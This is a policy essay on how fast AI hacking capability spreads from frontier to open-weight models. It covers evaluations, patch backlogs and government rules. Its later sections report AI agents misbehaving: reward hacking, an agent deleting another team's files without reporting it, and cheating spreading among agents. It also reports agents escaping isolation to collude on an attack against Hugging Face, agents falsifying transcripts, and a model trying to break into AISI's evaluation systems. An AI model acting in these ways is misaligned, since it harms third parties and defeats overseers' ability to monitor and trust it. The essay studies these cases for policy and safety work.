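AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, estimated how quickly frontier models were improving at hacking. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, this was a task that takes an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

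Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether the trend had changed or the two models' results were an isolated jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The doubling time measures progress at the frontier and doesn't directly measure how fast a capability spreads, but planners need both figures. If the length of task the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, an open-weight model four to seven months behind can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed model can. The lag could stay the same for years while the attacks that become widely available after it get much more serious.

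### How soon others caught up

In April, Anthropic estimated that another AI company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI took less than three weeks. On 25 April, 18 days after Anthropic's announcement, the independent tester raesene added GPT-5.5 to a set of hacking exercises (*Pentest Tests*, 2026). In AISI's tests on expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), a difference within the margin of error (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's May count.

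Even the shortest time in Anthropic's forecast was therefore more than five months too long. Defenders still had a buffer against most attackers, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders.

Anthropic put a comparable model of its own, Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June. Fable 5 is the filtered version of Mythos 5, the Preview's successor. The US government's order soon interrupted its sale for more than two weeks. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer filters.

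Open-weight models took longer. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, had got about as far. The leading American models were averaging 28.5 steps.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. On 8 December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach Claude Mythos 5's level. AISI tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

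| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network with antivirus software, attacker starts inside (23 steps) | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, step 20 on average | Completed 2 of 10, step 19 on average |
| Similar network with patched machines, attacker starts outside with one vulnerable website to aim at | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none of 10, step 21 at best |
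| Network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for these tests but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it, and it refused no requests. Each successful run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost about the same, each success would cost around $140 in total on the first network and $420 on the second.

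This result calls for some caution, because 10 or 12 attempts are too few to rule out modest differences between the models, and the networks again had no active defenders. AISI didn't test exploit development, where open-weight models had been further behind, and it compared Kimi with Mythos 5 rather than the Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI judged that the lag was roughly unchanged. But if the Preview was already about this good in April, the weights came out seven months after the capability became public.

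Moonshot had tried to limit the damage by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent. The failure rate doubled, but the released model was still far better than Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 percent. Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, so an attacker could have downloaded that instead.

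The table compares these dates with what people expected in April.

| What became available | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April | Forecast made in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model with similar cyber abilities | By 25 April | Under 3 weeks | 6 to 18 months (Anthropic) |
| A comparable Anthropic model on general sale, with filters | 9 June | 2 months | No date given |
| An open-weight model with similar abilities | 4 November | 7 months | 6 to 18 months (Lambert) |

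The result fell just inside Lambert's general range for open-weight models. Extrapolating from past trends would have given a later date, 11 to 14 months, if we add the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview to the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured. This sum is rough because the two organisations use different tests. The middle of the range was too late in all three forecasts. Anyone who had planned to have defences ready a year after the announcement, the middle of both Anthropic's and Lambert's ranges, would have been about five months late for the open weights.

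### How much time did withholding the model buy?

Withholding Mythos Preview clearly didn't buy all of the seven months. How much it bought depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise.

If Anthropic had sold the model in April with weak safeguards, criminals could have used it straight away. Compared with that, withholding it gained most of the time until late October, when Moonshot began offering a model that refused none of AISI's tasks. Compared with releasing it in April with filters like Fable's, withholding it gained only two months, and only against people who could get around the filters. Anthropic didn't have such filters in April, so the first comparison is probably fairer.

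Anthropic did not decide when the buffer would end in either case. Anthropic may have slowed Moonshot slightly by leaving Moonshot less to distil, but GPT-5.5 was on sale by late April.

The announcement may have been as useful as the delay, because every software company, including those without access, learned from it that the capability existed. By late May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update described many other organisations that had started checking their own code with models that anyone could buy.

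### Thousands of flaws and 629 patches

In the first weeks, up to 22 May, Anthropic's partners identified more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

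Anthropic was also scanning open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, and it keeps a public dashboard of the results. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quoted the dashboard's figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November to cover all its models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
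| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still unpatched tripled. In those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

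This probably exaggerates the problem. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of them will be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered some of its November totals after finding many duplicate reports. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't show how many people have done so.

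The main shortage was of people to fix the flaws. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. By contrast, companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool with Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they were fixing their own code with their own staff. For many organisations, early access to the strongest model may matter less than having engineers who can act on the results.

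In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. About five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck calculated that developers had fixed only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent. That percentage is a little unfair, because most of the findings were possible flaws that no maintainer had yet heard about. Of the roughly 2,300 findings that VulnCheck listed as reported or fixed, developers had fixed about 9 percent.

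Schneier's complaint is harder to answer. Anthropic can't publish details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, so it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the record. But the fingerprints don't help anyone judge today how serious the hidden flaws are.

### Who was left out, and what the hurry cost

About 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview for the first eight weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, the same day President Trump signed an executive order meant to bring such tools to rural hospitals and local utilities. Together, these roughly 200 organisations are a tiny fraction of those that attackers might target.

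Anthropic argued for starting with so few organisations because their software is used nearly everywhere, so one repair at Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects many others. This approach works well for organisations that install updates promptly. But those repairs don't help a utility running equipment its maker no longer supports, or one with flaws in software a contractor wrote only for it.

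By the autumn, the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were struggling to keep up. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical flaws that became public within a short time, including one in GitLab, a service that many programmers use to store code. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs, though he also thinks the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise.

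Patching quickly has its own risks. The Associated Press reported in November on outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. The government and the companies knew of no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack. But the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This is thin evidence about patching in general, and it doesn't involve Mythos. Still, an electricity company has good reason to test a patch before installing it on equipment that supplies power, which limits how much it can safely speed up the work.

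Nobody can say how many attacks the programme prevented, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model in April 2026. The case is better evidence of how long the buffer is and where repairs are delayed.

### No patch for the human body

Even this modest success depended on features of software that biology lacks. A model that finds a flaw can often help write the repair, which the developer can then send to every user at almost no cost. If a model helped someone design a more dangerous virus, a vaccine would take far longer to develop and deliver than a software update.

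Sharing biological findings would also be more dangerous than sharing software flaws. Software researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, because by then most users should have had time to protect themselves. A design for a virus might stay dangerous for decades, so it may never be safe to publish. Giving 50 organisations early access to a biological model would create 50 possible sources of leaks without giving any of them an equivalent of a patch.

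Withholding a biological model could still be worthwhile. Sellers of synthetic DNA might use early access to check whether their screening catches new kinds of dangerous sequences, and governments could stockpile protective equipment. The laboratory work an attacker must do may also add time, but the defences are slow to build. For example, the 340-day timetable for the new American policy on DNA screening is about four months longer than the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

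## Do governments' rules and risk assessments follow models or capabilities?

Most official rules on advanced AI focus on a model or the company that trained it, an approach strongly influenced by a proposal from July 2023. Few work like DNA order screening, which protects people whichever model an attacker has used.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that governments should regulate highly capable general-purpose models that might threaten public safety. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. They also argued that governments should intervene before a dangerous model is released because of the "proliferation problem", in which others copy, steal or reproduce the model.

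In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because these models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but American states have since used the 10²⁶ figure in their own laws.

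The table sorts the main instruments by what triggers them, who has to act and what they act on.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who acts | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The model's provider | The model |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties starting at $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | The developer's models and procedures |
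| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | A large frontier developer | The developer and, from 2028, an outside auditor | The same |
| Executive Order 14409, model reviews | A secret test of a model's cyber abilities | Developers that volunteer, and federal agencies | A model before release |
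| Executive Order 14409, defence work | The date of the order | Federal agencies | Government networks and critical infrastructure |
| US export controls of June 2026 | A decision about two named models | Anthropic | Foreigners' access to them |
| China's draft export controls | The export of a listed technology | The exporter | Its transfer abroad |

Only the defence work in the American order is not tied to a particular model, developer or exporter, and it is triggered by a date rather than a forecast.

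### A model a third of the size

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 took about twice the threshold amount of computing power, while training DeepSeek-V3, a later and more capable model, took only a third of it. The presumption would therefore cover GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3. This pair suggests that the computing power needed for a given ability falls 2.8-fold a year. If that continues, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations will take less than 10²⁵ after about 2.2 years.

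The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, using evidence such as its test results and number of users. In principle, this lets the law follow capabilities, but officials have to notice each model and justify classifying it.

They would have more trouble with people who modify a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who retrains an existing model generally becomes its provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Training an open-weight model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

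The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow it are expected to study market conditions and general trends as well as their own tests, and to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. Few other official documents call for a dated forecast, though each company's forecast covers only its own models.

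California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained with far fewer. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

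SB 53 handles one problem from the debate over marginal risk rather well. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in similar form, but only if a source other than a general-purpose AI model provides it. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to ignore a danger just because a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers.

New York's RAISE Act also sets its revenue threshold at $500 million and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

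New York came closer than the others to regulating a capability when it spreads to a smaller model. The version of the bill its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing power. A clause like this can cover a cheap copy if regulators can prove which model it came from, but not a rival model that reached the same capability independently.

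Missing small models isn't necessarily a mistake, because these laws are mainly meant to make the largest developers' conduct visible, which is a frontier target in Toner's terms, and a high threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork. California will also review its definitions every year from 2027. The thresholds are a problem only if people expect them to stop a fixed ability, such as hacking a badly defended utility, from spreading.

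### The file crosses the border

Foreign open-weight models are a harder test of these rules. A large Chinese model may well exceed the European threshold, and the AI Act would then apply in full, even if the developer publishes the weights. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels research institute CEPS, argues that Europe's rules apply beyond its border, but that downloadable files can cross it too. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations. Italy banned the company's app within 72 hours. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights, including from Hugging Face, which had no legal duty to stop them.

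American state laws have the same difficulty, and a foreign developer may also have too little revenue for the main duties to apply. A fine could matter to a company that wants to sell its services in California or Europe, but it wouldn't affect people who already have the company's model.

The US government has stronger powers over companies in its jurisdiction. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The export controls applied only to Anthropic's two named models, so restricting an equally capable model from another company would have required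 another order.

### What the American order left out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department acted. The order puts the defence work and the model reviews in separate sections (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Section 2 contains the defence work, including the clearinghouse, a search for grant money and the hiring of more specialists. Section 3 contains the secret tests and the trusted partners' early access. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

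The two parts connect at one point, because the defensive tools for rural hospitals and local utilities can include covered models. But a finding that a model has crossed the NSA's threshold doesn't release money or set a deadline for repairs, and the defence work would be the same however many models crossed it.

The order bases its threshold on ability, so in principle it could have covered any dangerous model, but the framework officials wrote to carry it out is narrower. Sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either term. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. A hosted model a year behind the frontier could apparently fall outside the framework too, even if it is as good at hacking as a model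 the framework covered the year before. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that narrow criteria could leave gaps.

Leaving out open models was partly a practical choice. The framework depends on developers' cooperation before release, and Chinese companies have little reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3, and described restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Leaving out open models also suits American policy on them. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice abroad.

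This doesn't explain why an American company's open-weight model should go untested before its weights are released, the last moment when anyone can withhold them. Officials may have seen the problem, since Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

### How much of the order has the government carried out?

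The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Three days later, officials showed it to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but didn't publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

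In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

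There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them, or hackers could learn what the NSA worries about. Hiding the criteria for trusted partners is harder to defend, because a rural utility can't tell whether it is eligible or what it would need to change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the standards agency NIST publish criteria based on what each partner does. It also objects to the NSA both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already work with the agencies and don't depend on AI companies for money.

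Reviews of individual models have gone ahead, though some began before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July and that Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, also exists, though it started late. It mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). When Gold Eagle launched, the administration hadn't announced which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but said Gold Eagle could help organisations decide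 which flaws to fix first. That would be useful, given the large backlog of reported flaws.

### Bills in Congress and a list in Beijing

Congress could make some of this compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. These bills are mostly stronger versions of model-specific planning. They could slow the arrival of a dangerous ability, but blocking a model in California wouldn't prevent a similar one from appearing in Hangzhou.

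China's draft export controls of 16 October seem to follow capabilities only in part. They list 23 AI technologies and don't name particular models, but how they apply also depends on how the technology is made available. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

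The exemption is sensible in one respect, since a licence can't bring back a published file. But a capability reaches the most people through publication. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and the draft might help with that if officials used licensing to hold back a dangerous open-weight release. Simplified licensing may make them more likely to approve it.

### Official tests that cover many suppliers

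Government researchers track capabilities across companies and countries. UK AISI publishes trend reports on frontier models and runs the same hacking exercises on open-weight and closed models. CAISI, its American counterpart, has a comparison of American and Chinese models' cyber abilities going back to early 2025. According to The Decoder, the comparison uses a scale like chess Elo ratings, and both countries' scores are rising.

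CAISI has also become faster at testing individual Chinese models. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month the model came out, and found it the most capable Chinese model but still behind the leading American models. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release.

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 before its open release. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The assessment showed that the next open-weight model would be much better than GLM-5.2 at attacking a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11 on average, according to TechInformed, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. This was valuable information for anyone running a weakly defended network, but it came at most 11 days before the promised release.

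The *International AI Safety Report*, backed by more than 30 countries and several international organisations, summarises the evidence on many kinds of risk and on how well society could withstand them. By design, it doesn't recommend policies, which probably helps governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document.

None of these assessments appears to trigger spending or defensive work automatically. AISI isn't a regulator, CAISI can't order utilities to act, and the American framework excludes the open-weight models that CAISI tests. An official who reads that an open-weight model can attack small companies may ask for more money but may not get it.

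Most of the responses to Chinese models that American officials have considered are also restrictions. Axios lists trade restrictions on the developers, a public warning against using their models, and a rule that would make American companies that host Chinese models accept liability for breaches. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues against banning Chinese models or ignoring their risks, and recommends that the government gather evidence first. Restrictions might keep American companies from relying on an insecure model, but they would not protect those companies from criminals who have downloaded it.

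Assessments can still lead to action without a formal trigger. Mythos Preview helped prompt Executive Order 14409 within two months, which is quick for a government. But the government was responding to one famous model that an American company had announced with a warning. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would have been better evidence that the buffer was running out, but they led mostly to talk of restrictions.

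### Deciding in advance what a warning should set off

Several research groups have proposed ways to connect assessments with action. The most general plan, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) before Mythos. It argued that waiting for full evidence would be "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because the mitigations take time to develop. It recommended that the federal government get better at noticing new dangers, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents.

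CNAS would put CAISI in charge of coordinating work on AI risks across the government. Officials would write contingency plans for particular scenarios, so they could act faster when one occurred, and rehearse them with companies. They would also prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation failed. CNAS's main recommendations don't specify which result should put a plan into effect.

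Rosen and Covino, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), come closer to proposing a real trigger. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to develop indicators that show when capabilities are approaching a dangerous level, including in other countries. Each indicator would have a response agreed beforehand, such as tighter export controls or more investment in automated defence. They also want national laboratories to work with infrastructure operators on tools for finding and repairing flaws in industrial systems. They ask for at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

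Results from 2026 give a rough idea of how much warning such a trigger could provide. Suppose a government had planned to start paying for small utilities' repairs once any model could complete, on average, half of AISI's 32-step attack. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in the results AISI published in April, more than six months before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the rule had counted only open-weight models, Kimi K3 would have triggered it in July, a little over three months before that release. Counting closed models would therefore have roughly doubled the warning, but it would also cause more false alarms if open-weight developers fall behind.

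This example relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in advance that step 16 would be a good place to draw the line. A government could limit the cost of a mistake by having the first warning trigger only cheap measures, such as inspecting utilities and designing the repairs.

CEPS concentrates on enforcement. It wants the EU's AI Office to test offensive cyber abilities itself, after Europe's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. It also wants legal duties for platforms that distribute model files, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. On 17 June, CEPS described a pessimistic scenario in which an open model equivalent to Mythos would appear within 18 months. Even that proved too slow, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out just 20 weeks after CEPS described the scenario.

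The duties CEPS proposes for platforms could slow casual users and give officials somewhere to send a warning. But a determined attacker could still get the files through mirrors and torrents, which CEPS cites in its argument against simple bans.

### Who would have to obey?

A common objection to basing laws on the spread of capabilities is that a law has to apply to someone. A court can fine OpenAI for failing to report an incident, but when ten developers and thousands of anonymous users have each contributed a little to the spread of hacking ability, it may be impossible to decide who broke the rule. Regulators also need a trigger they can defend in court, and the number of operations in a training run is easier to prove than a forecast that criminals will have a capability by next autumn.

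This is a strong argument for keeping some rules on models, but a much weaker one against planning for diffusion, because the organisations that need protection, such as sellers of synthetic DNA and power utilities, are usually easy to identify. The EU's NIS2 Directive already makes many energy companies and hospitals responsible for their cybersecurity, and the most important ones face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive requires their protection to be proportionate to the risk, so a regulator could reasonably argue that the standard rises when a capable hacking model becomes free to download, without having to prove who made the model.

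A 2021 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA also offers a precedent for a trigger that doesn't depend on identifying an attacker. Binding Operational Directive 22-01 told civilian federal agencies to fix security flaws that CISA had publicly listed as already used by attackers, normally within two weeks for recent flaws. Evidence of attacks outside these agencies could therefore create a duty for the agencies, which CISA could supervise. An official finding about what open-weight models can do could trigger a similar directive, which would give more warning than waiting for the first attacks.

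However, CISA can issue such orders only to federal agencies. Congress would have to extend them to private utilities, and the smallest might be unable to comply. NIS2 generally exempts small companies for a similar reason. If a rural electricity company can't afford to replace its equipment, fining it wouldn't make its customers safer.

The government would therefore have to take on some of the duty, as an obligation to pay when the warning comes. The American order stops well short of this because its closing provisions make everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations". Even a well-designed trigger would have done little for such a company unless Congress had already voted the money.

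## Which risks still need planning around a particular model?

An AI system can do harm that nobody asked for, and it can do so inside the company that built it. Planning for diffusion can miss both problems because it assumes that the danger comes from people who obtain a capability, and that they obtain it some time after the first developer. Paying for a rural utility's repairs, for example, would help only a little with either problem.

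### Similar skills, different conduct

When criminals will be able to download a hacking model depends mainly on how capable the available models are, because criminals will try to get whatever they can out of any model. Harm from a model's own conduct depends both on its capabilities and on how its developer trained it.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies an automated check without doing the job properly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and didn't report it.

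| Model | Runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

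A customer who gave each model 1,000 similar tasks could expect about eight instances of cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. But these averages don't adjust for ability, so training may not explain the whole gap. A weaker model might cheat more because it can't do the task honestly.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* addresses this more directly, using an automated monitor to review models' attempts at AISI's hacking tests. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less than others. AISI concluded that the details of training substantially shape this behaviour. OpenAI's simulated tests are consistent with this, since Astra behaved far better in them than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. So even if planners know when a capability will spread, somebody still has to test a particular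 model to find out how it will behave.

The cheating rates have other limits. They measure how often a model cheats, not how much damage it does. The order of the best few models is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan's ranking is also quite different for resistance to hidden instructions in the material models read, where Google's newest models are among the strongest. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private tests to AI developers.

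A model that behaves well alone may also behave badly in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

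This matters even for the model at the top of Gray Swan's table. If each of 256 agents independently had a 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat is about 87 percent (1 − 0.992²⁵⁶), and others might then copy it. The two studies used different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests testers should examine a model in the kind of group in which customers will use it.

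METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. It can't show how common such cases are, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Hugging Face had no buffer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat. Around 700 joined the attack, which began on 11 July and largely ended the next day. They apparently attacked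 more to learn how the exercises were scored than to steal the answers.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main model involved was an internal one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that week, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Most of the harm therefore came from a model that no customer could use, and Hugging Face could not have foreseen it from any estimate of the diffusion lag. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

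In the earlier example, defenders finished an 18-month job five months late. If the danger starts as soon as the first model exists, they have only the four months of warning and finish 14 months late. Four months is a generous assumption, because outsiders often don't know what a company is testing.

Only the developer can do much at this stage. It can isolate the agents properly, watch what they do, and check that their exercises can be completed. Assessing each model just before release would be too late, so OpenAI's new rule for monitoring training and internal tests fits this risk better.

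METR's investigation can't show whether the new rule will work. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. The investigation did not cover safeguards, planned fixes or a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications were mostly obvious experiments, but they are a concern for a company that relies on such records to supervise its models.

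Better defences at the target can still help. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that it had mistakenly made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Precautions against criminals may therefore also stop a misbehaving model, if they are already in place.

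### What if research speeds up?

Planners usually extrapolate from past progress to forecast when a capability will spread. AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress, making the forecast dates too late for every danger at once.

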